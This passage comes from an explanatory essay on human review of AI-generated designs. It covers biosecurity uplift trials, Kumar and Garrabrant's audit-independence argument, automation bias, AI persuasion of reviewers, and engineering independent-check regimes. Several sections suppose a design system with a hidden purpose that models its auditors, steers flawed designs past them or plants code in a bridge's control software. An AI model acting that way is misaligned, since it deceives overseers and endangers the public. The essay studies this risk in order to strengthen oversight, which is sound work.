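The trial has limits as evidence about institutional knowledge. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose from a stock of materials, so they never had to set up a laboratory or persuade a supplier to sell to them, which are the open steps that cause an outsider the most trouble. The LLMs were not restricted systems, since they had learned from large amounts of human writing. They also dated from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial could show a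 larger benefit.

In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, a researcher who helped run the trial stresses that it directly addresses only what novices can do, and that studies of expert teams still need to follow. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial gives that claim little support for beginners working alone and does not test it for people with training.

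### Experts following an AI's protocol

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a standard laboratory technique for copying DNA, using a harmless test system, and had expert scientists implement its changes. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), the scientists only carried out the modified protocols, uploaded the results and answered clarifying questions. After several rounds, the best combination of changes yielded 79 times as many verified copies as the original protocol from the same amount of DNA.

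The scientists contributed more than that description suggests. With OpenAI, they chose a well-understood technique with a clear measure of success and quick results. When GPT-5 proposed something that needed materials the laboratory lacked, the scientists put it off to a later round, so which ideas were tested early depended partly on what was in stock. They also retested the eight most promising protocols for one part of the process, and many performed less well the second time. A novice who stopped after the first measurement might have kept the wrong protocol.

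A side experiment gives a rough idea of how much skilled handling matters. A robot carried out both the standard protocol and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improved version outperformed the standard one by about as much as it did when people did the work, but with either protocol the robot obtained only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies, the measure of success, as people did. OpenAI says the likely reasons include the finer points of manual cell handling, imprecise measurement of liquids, and temperature control.

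This was a demonstration by two companies, and nobody gave the same protocols to beginners, so we cannot know from it how much of the 79-fold gain depended on expertise. Comparing it with the novice trial is suggestive at most, because the tasks were different and the novices could use GPT-5 only from day 28 of the eight weeks.

Experts also decide what to try next, which remains difficult for the latest models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records a laboratory had when it made a real decision, then compared their proposals with that decision. The two best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. There were only 20 tasks, and a proposal that differs from the laboratory's decision is not necessarily worse. *LabBench* also reports that one-sentence hints showed the agents already had the relevant knowledge. An experienced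 implementer may therefore need to add very little to make an AI's plan work, which favours the view that people can easily replace withheld knowledge.

### Errors, misuse and hidden purposes

Withholding institutional knowledge does almost nothing to prevent an honest design error. An optimiser with knowledge of town councils would still have designed the deck that sways. The restriction could even add errors, because the more steps the optimiser leaves open, the more often someone will fill one in without knowing the assumptions behind the design. For example, a production manager who replaces a weld with bolts may make the deck less stiff than the calculations require. Skilled implementers catch some of these errors, but beginners may follow a faulty instruction to the end.

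The restriction is weak against a malicious operator. The corrupt official already knows which reviewer is lenient, and needs the optimiser only for the engineering. In the earlier example, he raises the flaw's chance of passing from 0.8% to near certainty, whatever the optimiser knows. He also has staff who will complete the open steps for him, perhaps without seeing enough of the plan to suspect anything. Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle for a person acting alone, but the evidence for this comes from mid-2025 models and does not cover trained people or organised groups.

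The restriction is most useful against a design with a hidden purpose, where the system would have to work out how to get the flaw past people. If the optimiser does not know who will check the damper's control software, or whether anyone will, it cannot choose the reviewer or tailor a reassuring explanation to him. This protection depends on the developers actually keeping the knowledge out, and on the reviewers not all having the same blind spot. For example, if no one in the town reads control software, the optimiser can get its code onto the bridge without knowing anything about the town.

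## What human approval of a design proves

Keeping a system ignorant of people can stop it from steering a flaw past reviewers. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that it also makes the reviewers' approval better evidence that a design is sound, because the system could not predict what they would like.

### Auditing a transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers think it is probably safe, but they aren't sure. They run it in isolation on invented data about a city, then on stranger data to see whether it still behaves sensibly. It returns reasonable-looking networks, with arguments, measurements and other evidence for them. The developers must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build the result.

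If the system knows a great deal about tunnels, timetables and passenger numbers but nothing about how planners judge a proposal, a bad network could look good to them only by accident. If the system can also predict what planners approve of, it may choose a network that suits their judgement better than it suits the city. The planners are unlikely to notice, because their judgement is the only test. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to happen to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

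They compare the problem to an exam. A student's mark is a fair guide to what she knows if she learned the material, but if she studied only past papers, it mostly measures how well she takes exams, and the higher it goes, the less it reveals about her knowledge.

In the essay's terms, the developers want an independent audit, one in which what the system knows is independent of how the auditors judge. Hiring a second reviewer from another firm, as engineers often do, would not restore that independence if the system could predict both reviewers.

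### What an approval adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument more exact. The share of approved designs that are flawed is

P(flawed | approved) = P(approved | flawed) × P(flawed) ÷ P(approved)

Suppose one design in ten is flawed and reviewers pass 95% of the sound ones. If they also pass 20% of the flawed ones, they approve 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 87.5% of all designs. Flawed designs make up 0.02 ÷ 0.875 of these, or 2.3%. Now suppose the system can predict what reviewers will approve, and its flawed designs look good enough to pass 80% of the time. Flawed designs then make up 8.6% of those approved.

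| Flawed designs that pass review | How many times as likely a sound design is to pass | Flawed designs among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, approval provides no information, because reviewers pass sound and flawed designs equally often. An unintended design error probably belongs near the top of the table, and a flaw that serves a hidden purpose could belong near the bottom.

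The reviewers would have trouble noticing the change from their own records. They approve 87.5% of designs in the first case and 93.5% in the second, and might think the designs had improved.

These figures are invented, and they assume that both systems produce equally many flawed designs. Knowledge of people could also reduce the number of flaws. A system that knows how much passengers dislike changing trains may well draw a better network. In this example, it would have to cut the share of flawed designs from 10% to about 2.7% to make up for the weaker review. That large improvement is possible, so the argument doesn't settle which system a city should use. But a city that chose the system with knowledge of people would be relying more on the system and less on the reviewers.

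### Rejecting designs until one passes

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some of the problem remains even if the system has no human model. When auditors find a flaw, the developers will probably reject the design, adjust the system and try again. Over several versions, this unintentionally favours systems whose designs get past the auditors, whether or not the designs are good.

Of 100 designs from the first row of the table, 90 are sound, 8 have flaws that reviewers notice, and 2 have flaws that reviewers miss. Requesting a fresh design after each rejection does no harm by itself, since the share of approved designs that are flawed stays at 2.3%. Adjusting the system is what causes harm. Suppose the developers change it until the eight noticeable flaws no longer appear.

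- If the changes cure all eight, 98 designs are sound and two have hidden flaws. About 2.1% of approved designs are flawed.
- If the changes cure four and merely make the other four harder to see, 94 designs are sound and six have hidden flaws. About 6.3% of approved designs are flawed.

Reviewers pass about 95% of designs in either case, so they cannot tell from the pass rate which has happened. They would have to find out what the developers changed and why the flaw went away.

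Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors. Developers might go through a dozen versions, while such a system could check thousands of candidates against its prediction of the auditors' reaction before anyone saw one. The difference would shrink if developers trained the system directly on a long record of approvals and rejections, since the system could learn what auditors accept.

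### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who doubted that a system ignorant of people could help much with strategy, gave the audit argument only a little weight, partly because of how much information a useful system needs about what people want. Developers have to pick out the behaviour they want from an enormous range of possible behaviours. Each bit of information about what people want halves that range, so ten bits reduce it to about a thousandth. A system that receives fewer bits will be less useful, and one that correctly interprets many of them must understand people fairly well.

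Shah also thought such a system would be harder to supervise. People can supervise a design system by judging only its results, such as whether a simulated bridge stays up, and this feedback need not contain much information about the people giving it. But a system trained only on results might use any sort of reasoning, including kinds its developers would find alarming. If people also judge how it reasons, their feedback contains information about how they think. In a discussion with Garrabrant, Shah suggested this might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. A sales system would already contain so much human information that the difference would hardly matter.

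Garrabrant replied with a reason that he now considered stronger, which the 2019 essay had left out. He thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A rule against thinking about people at all would therefore be easier to enforce. Shah agreed that supervision gets harder as a task comes closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that people could manage it. He also doubted that a far more capable system would stay ignorant of people, because if it wanted resources, it would have a reason to learn about the world, including people.

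The two men were mostly comparing intuitions about systems that did not exist. Both positions depend on how well people can tell good machine advice from bad, and there is more evidence on that narrower question.

### How well experts judge a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An engineer makes the first kind if she copies a wrong load from the optimiser, and the second if she overlooks the swaying deck because the optimiser's warnings don't include it.

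Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

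One experiment comes close to the Bayes example. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

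In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases (65%) where at least one citation seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where none did. Apparent support also made them more likely to accept correct advice, but by a smaller factor.

| | Took up CORA's correct advice after a wrong answer | Took up CORA's wrong advice after a right answer | Ratio |
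|---|---|---|---|
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 34% | 8% | 4.3 |
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 77% | 65% | 1.2 |

The ratios are close to those in the first two rows of the invented example. The match is partly luck, and the two columns describe physicians who started from different positions. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's ability to tell good advice from bad can fall by roughly as much as in the example.

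Trusting the citations was sensible on average, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer and on only 65.8% of the others. Trusting them failed the physicians in the minority of cases where CORA, without trying to mislead anyone, cited a passage that was about the right disease but did not establish the answer.

The figures warrant some caution because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in a passage. The numbers are also small, and the questions were based on written cases rather than real patients.

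*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses appeared in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which is roughly what a reviewer does when she approves or rejects a design.

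The result also depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the same researchers' experiment with photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, review will get weaker as design systems improve, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same.

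The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but newer trials have not overturned the finding. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These experiments measure average accuracy, with AI systems that make ordinary mistakes, so neither result means that a town should dismiss its structural engineer. An engineer who wrongly rejects several good bridge designs but stops one that would collapse might lower the average and still be well worth employing.

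### Choosing among designs

Engineers have much less evidence of this kind than doctors. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025), 156 university students picked the best drone for a job, such as monitoring wildfires, from sets of AI-generated designs. Of the students, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and the rest studied engineering. Sometimes they saw a picture of each candidate, sometimes its performance figures, and sometimes both. They chose best with the figures alone. Adding pictures made their choices worse, apparently because they preferred drones that looked conventional and symmetrical. They also did worse when they had more candidates to choose from.

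This seems to favour giving reviewers numbers and little else, but numbers help reviewers most when someone other than the designer has produced them. Here the figures came from a simulator that the researchers ran, and those figures determined which drone counted as best. The footbridge optimiser, by contrast, supplies its own calculations. If they are wrong, an engineer who looks only at the numbers has one fewer chance to notice a problem.

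*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) reports a small study of a tool for designing gear trains, in which one experienced designer took the AI's top suggestion. When the tool rated every option equally, he became frustrated instead of falling back on his own judgement. This is one person's behaviour, so it shows only that an experienced designer can rely on the tool in this way.

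### What makes people check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Recalculating a bridge takes far more work than correcting a label, so the effort may also deter engineers from checking an AI's design.

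Some remedies have support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before they see it. The town could ask its engineer to estimate the loads before she opens the optimiser's file. Explanations can make people trust an AI too much, but they help when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. That condition rules out designs the reviewer cannot follow at all. Incentives may also help. In an experiment with 180 participants, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing the reward scheme significantly reduced over-reliance.

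It is unclear how far these experiments apply to professional review. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that many used lay participants and that about a third simulated the AI rather than using a real one. A structural engineer has training, has more than a few minutes to review a design, and could lose her licence over a mistake. But she also has other projects, and a long run of sound designs from the same optimiser would give her less and less reason to look closely.

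### Persuasion in a conversation and in a design file

A system that can talk to its reviewers has more ways to win their approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

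The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online volunteers, so the results do not establish that AI can persuade a structural engineer to approve a bad bridge. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a system with bad aims might influence the judgement of people who audit AI systems, but they did not test this.

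Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

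Among participants surveyed again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is less reassuring for a bridge than for an election campaign, because a permit officer needs to be convinced only once.

A design file leaves less room for this sort of persuasion. The footbridge optimiser sends its drawings, calculations and parts list, then stops. It cannot notice the engineer's doubts about a joint and send more arguments to reassure her. She can read at her own pace, ignore the commentary and work out the load on the joint herself. Policy questions seldom have an answer she could calculate. No experiment in this literature compares the two formats directly, but the results on speed and volume at least suggest that a fixed file is safer.

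The advantage is easy to lose, though. A file can contain thousands of pages of claims, and its most persuasive part may be the one-page summary, which goes to a finance director who cannot check the calculations. The town can limit this by asking for drawings and figures in a fixed format and having its own staff write the summary. Revisions are harder to deal with, because if the engineer returns the drawings with her objections and the optimiser answers each one in the next version, the exchange becomes a slow conversation.

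## Independent checking as engineers practise it

When a structural engineer calculates the load on a joint herself, it matters much less how convincing the optimiser's account of it is. For structures whose failure could kill people, some authorities require an independent check, meaning a review by someone who did not produce the design, does not depend on whoever did, and works from separate calculations. Germany and Britain both do this for large structures but protect the checker's independence in different ways.

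### Germany's checking engineers

Germany's states recognise certain senior engineers as *Prüfingenieure*, or checking engineers. Bavaria's interior ministry sets out the role in an ordinance, the *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (2007). Candidates need at least ten years' relevant experience, five of them spent preparing the calculations that show a structure will stand up. They must also satisfy an examination committee, and may retake its examination only twice.

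The building authority appoints the checking engineer, who acts on its behalf "in a sovereign capacity", according to FIM Portal, a German government catalogue of public services. She must refuse the job if she, her staff or her business partners have already worked on the project, for example as its designer or contractor. She may not have an interest in selling products connected with her work.

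Whoever orders the check must pay a fee based on the value of the structure and how difficult it is to analyse. Discounts are illegal, so engineers can't compete for work by offering a cheaper and quicker review. The basic fee covers checking the calculations, and checking the drawings adds another half of that fee. Some complex structures can be checked only by building a separate computer model of the whole structure, and for these engineers may charge up to another three quarters of the basic fee. Bavaria therefore doesn't require engineers to recalculate everything from scratch. They must establish that the calculations are complete and correct, and how much they recalculate depends on the structure.

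She then reports to the authority and monitors construction, for which spot checks are enough. *Challenges when enhancing the infrastructure*, a conference paper by German engineers, treats this supervision and the design review as the two foundations of structural safety in Germany.

For some buildings, the owner hires a recognised expert instead. The owner pays the expert but cannot give instructions about the check. An expert who cannot certify the structure must tell the building authority immediately, and the owner needs a serious reason, such as the expert's death or long illness, to have someone else certify the construction. So an owner who dislikes the expert's objections can't easily switch to another expert halfway through.

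### Britain's Category 3 check

The British procedure dates from a series of bridge collapses during construction around 1970, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Australia, Germany and Austria. The transport ministry then decided to keep examining the principles of a design but not its arithmetic, and to require a certificate that somebody else had checked both.

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025 edition, since superseded) sorts structures into four categories. Category 3, the most demanding, includes structures with a span of more than 50 metres, suspension bridges, movable bridges, structures with critical parts that are hard to inspect, and anything with "unconventional, novel or esoteric design aspects". If the town's footbridge came under these rules, an unusual design from the optimiser could put it in Category 3 even with a short span.

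A Category 3 design goes through these steps:

1. The designer writes an "approval in principle", which records the loads, standards and methods of analysis for the project. The designer, the checker and the approval authority all sign it.
2. The designer proposes a checker from a separate organisation, and the authority decides whether that organisation has enough experience and competence.
3. The checker builds its own models of the structure. The two teams may compare results, but they may not exchange calculation sheets, and they don't have to use the same method.
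4. The checker confirms that the drawings and specifications match the calculations. If the two teams disagree and cannot settle it, they must tell the authority.
5. A team leader and a senior representative of each organisation sign certificates that they have used professional skill and care. Construction cannot start until the authority accepts them.

The authority will not review detailed calculations even if the designer sends them. Its staff judge the assumptions and rely on the checker to check the calculations. The project's contracts determine who pays the checker, so the designer may both propose and hire it. In this respect the British arrangement gives weaker protection than the Bavarian one, although the authority can refuse a checker it considers unsuitable.

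The approval in principle is also a weak point. If the footbridge's document, like the brief, leaves out the sideways push of people walking, the designer and the checker could do careful, separate calculations and both miss the sway. The checker is supposed to report anything in the document that needs to change, but has to notice the omission first. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under the crowds when it opened in 2000 that it closed within days. Design codes at the time gave engineers little guidance about this effect.

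### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep people safe, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, and each level requires roughly ten times the reliability of the one below. The person who assesses the system must also be more independent at higher levels. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces part of the standard's table of these independence requirements.

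| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A different person |
| SIL 2 | A different person or a different department, depending on the project |
| SIL 3 | A different department or a different organisation, depending on the project |
| SIL 4 | A different organisation |

Where the table leaves a choice, there is reason to choose the more independent assessor if the design is new or complex, or if the team has little experience of similar designs. These reasons would apply to many designs from an AI system.

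According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required for functional*, a firm's own assessors can count as a "different organisation" if their management and resources are separate from the development team's. These grades describe whom the assessor answers to, so they are a good guide to whether anyone can pressure him into approving, but a poorer guide to whether he will make the same mistake as the designer. Two unrelated companies that use the same analysis software, or put the same questions to the same AI model, could count as fully independent under these grades and still make the same error.

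### Three checks and a shared blind spot

If three independent checks each miss 20% of flaws, together they miss 0.8%, as in the earlier example of randomly assigned reviewers. Out of 1,000 flawed designs, 8 get through.

Now suppose that 30% of the first checker's misses are shared blind spots, which the other two checkers are bound to miss as well. Of the 200 designs that pass the first check, 60 have flaws of this kind and pass all three. The other 140 face two useful checks, and 140 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 5.6 of them get through. The total is 65.6 designs, or about 6.6%, which is eight times as many as before. (This assumes that the later checkers miss 20% of the flaws they are capable of seeing. If 20% is instead their miss rate for all flaws, the total is 6.3%.)

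| Share of the first checker's misses that all checkers share | Pass one check | Pass two | Pass three | Pass four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 200 | 64 | 36.8 | 31.4 |
| 30% | 200 | 88 | 65.6 | 61.1 |

With 30% overlap, a fourth checker stops only four or five more flawed designs, and at least 60 would still get through however many checkers were added. Halving the overlap would stop almost 29 more without adding anyone. A town with money for one more review should therefore probably look for a reviewer who works differently from those it already has.

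The best-known evidence that separate teams share mistakes comes from software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases.

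Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In a few cases, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

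The experiment tested people who wrote programs, most of them students, so it doesn't provide a figure for professional reviewers, but it does make independence risky to assume. Later work on programs of this kind found that checks written into a program could expose faults that comparing all the versions' answers had missed, which gives some support for using different kinds of check.

Language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting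 as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

These results come mainly from test questions with known answers, so the 60% cannot simply replace the 30% in the bridge calculation. They are still a reason not to count three AI reviewers as three independent checks, particularly if the same kind of AI produced the design. The overlap may have changed in newer models, but anyone who plans to rely on such reviewers could measure it by giving them designs with known flaws and counting how many flaws they all miss.

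### How many errors checkers find

The 20% miss rate in the example is invented because good figures for structural engineering are scarce. In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied three kinds of check: engineers checking their own work, a detailed check by someone else, and a broad overview. They proposed mathematical models of how the chance of finding an error depends on its size, the time available and the checker's experience. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates who reassessed their own examination answers, and the rest from surveys of practising engineers. Stewart and Melchers called the results preliminary, and neither source shows directly how often a professional checker finds a serious error in a real bridge.

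An older study, Matousek and Schneider (1976), examined about 800 cases of structural damage. It judged that the next person in the process, taking ordinary care, could have noticed about a third of the errors, and that additional checks could have revealed more than half. The figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how many errors checkers find in practice, and the investigators made these judgements in hindsight, when they already knew which part had failed.

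### The Florida footbridge

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto a busy road and killed six people. Contractors had moved its main span, a 174-foot concrete truss, into place five days earlier, and a crew was tightening steel rods inside a cracked diagonal member when the span fell. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

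The board blamed calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, which had underestimated the force on the connection between that diagonal and the deck and overestimated the connection's strength. An independent recalculation should catch this kind of honest error. Florida required an independent review of the design, and another engineering firm, Louis Berger, carried one out and certified the plans.

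Louis Berger had built its own computer model of the finished bridge, but it did not check whether the connections were strong enough or analyse the construction stages, including the period when the main span would stand without the rest of the structure. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested doing both at the start, but the budget and schedule agreed with FIGG did not allow for them. Louis Berger had first offered to do the review for $110,000 in ten weeks, and after negotiation agreed to $61,000 and seven weeks. It also lacked the state qualification for reviewing a concrete bridge of this complexity.

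FIGG, whose work was under review, chose the reviewer and negotiated the price, so it had a say in how thorough the review would be. A ban on discounts, like Bavaria's, would have prevented the haggling. A written scope that the state had to approve might have been more useful, because a reviewer who receives the full fee can still leave the connections unchecked.

A later chance for an independent check was also missed. Cracks appeared before the move and grew afterwards, and FIGG's engineers concluded that the cracks posed no safety problem. No independent engineer reviewed their plan to retighten the rods. The board criticised this lack of review too, and it faulted the other organisations involved for not closing the road. Under the British procedure, a change to the work that affects the structure has to go back to the approval authority. An AI's revision to a design in response to a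 problem on site needs a second check for the same reason, and it comes when people are in a hurry.

### When the manufacturer employs the reviewers

Aircraft certification in the United States relies heavily on delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to confirm, on its behalf, that parts of an aircraft meet the rules. The manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. The arrangement is practical because these engineers know the aircraft and the FAA does not have enough staff to review everything itself.

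Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the weaknesses of independent checking. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the tail's horizontal surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

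An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's information about MCAS was scattered across documents and went to separate groups, which made the system's full effect hard to see. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who acted for the FAA. Even skilled and honest reviewers could therefore lack the information or the freedom to object.

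Structural engineers have faced proposals to move in the same direction. *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017) describes an intense European debate about how far companies' internal inspections could replace outside checks. An AI developer would also be relying on delegation if it used its own staff, or a second model of its own, to review the first model's designs. The MAX case suggests that the outside authority would at least need to choose for itself some of the systems it examines, and to hear about every change that makes a system more powerful.

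### What carries over to AI designs

Much of this practice would work as well for a machine's design as for a person's. A public authority can appoint the checker, set the fee and approve the scope. The checker can build her own model without seeing the optimiser's calculations, which also protects her from automation bias. These steps don't require anyone to understand how the optimiser reached its design, as long as an engineer can analyse the result.

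However, the rule against exchanging calculations would need tightening. Under the British procedure, the designer and the checker are each responsible for the software they use, but the steps above don't stop them from using the same program. If both rely on one AI model to choose the loads and set up the analysis, they can get the same wrong answer without breaking the rule. A city could require the checker to use a different method and to derive the loads from the site rather than from the designer's brief. Even then, the designer's and checker's AI models might have been trained on much of the same material.

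Another difficulty is that checking procedures assume the designer wants the bridge to stand. The checker looks hardest where past structures have failed, and she compares the design with codes that engineers wrote in response to those failures. This works well for finding a joint that is too weak, but a design with a hidden purpose may have nothing wrong with its joints. An engineer whose task is to confirm that the bridge will stand has little reason to open the damper's control software. A separate set of calculations should expose a weak bridge, so a malicious operator would gain more by influencing the brief or, as in Florida, the scope of the review.

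The number of designs may be the hardest constraint. In Bavaria, a checking engineer may accept a job only if she has time to monitor the construction too, and she must be able to supervise everything her staff do. When one order includes several identical structures, the main checking fee for each structure after the first falls to a tenth, because she can reuse most of the work. An optimiser that designs each bridge for its own site removes that saving. It might produce 100 different designs in an afternoon, but if a full check takes an experienced engineer three weeks, checking them all would take her 300 weeks, or about six years.

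A town can reduce the work by having only its chosen design checked, but that doesn't help a country in which thousands of towns order bridges at once. Suppose they build 10,000 bridges and one design in ten is flawed. With three checks and the 30% overlap from the earlier example, about 66 flawed bridges would open to the public. Training more checkers would shorten the queue, but it would hardly reduce that number unless the new checkers could catch flaws the old ones missed.

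## Designs that their builders cannot explain

Some designs cannot be checked independently because people cannot analyze them. Their parts may work together in ways that no textbook describes, or they may have so many ordinary parts that nobody could examine them all.

### Unfamiliar structures

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published a circuit that he had evolved rather than designed by hand. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip and no clock. A computer loaded random configurations onto a real chip, scored each one's output, and bred new configurations from the best. After several thousand generations, the circuit told the signals apart almost perfectly.

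Thompson had more trouble finding out how it worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, so according to the logic diagram they had no effect on it, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a fixed value. They presumably influenced neighbouring cells through a physical effect that the diagram omits, such as interference through their shared power supply. The circuit also performed worse in a different part of the same chip, and worked properly only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range in which it had evolved. Later analysis explained only part of the mechanism.

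NASA's evolved antenna looked just as odd but was much easier to trust. In 2006, the agency's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites carrying antennas that resemble mangled paper clips. An evolutionary program had chosen the length and angle of each piece of wire, using a simulator to score the shapes. In ground tests, a pair of evolved antennas was about 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design. Nobody could give a reason for each bend, but the physics of radio waves in a wire is well understood, so engineers could predict how the whole antenna would perform and then measure it.

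Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton took a similar approach to wireless chips in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They trained a neural network to predict how metal patterns of almost any shape would handle high-frequency signals, then used it to search for patterns with the properties they wanted. This was much faster than designing by hand, and the resulting chips performed well over a wide range of frequencies. Sengupta said the structures look random and people cannot really understand them. He added that human designers still had to correct some of the method's mistakes.

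A design-only system is unlikely to produce anything quite like Thompson's circuit, because it has to test its designs in a simulator instead of on a physical chip. However, a long search can exploit errors in a simulator just as Thompson's search exploited the quirks of a chip. A design that relied on those errors would look excellent until somebody built it, and reviewers would have no familiar structure to compare it with.

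### A million lines of new code

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used Anthropic's Claude models to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he was not a neutral judge of the result.

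Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. The first translation took around two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it compiled. Claude then worked through about 1,600 compiler errors and the failing tests. After 11 days, Sumner accepted a change that added 1,009,272 lines. At ten lines a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need 210 days to read them.

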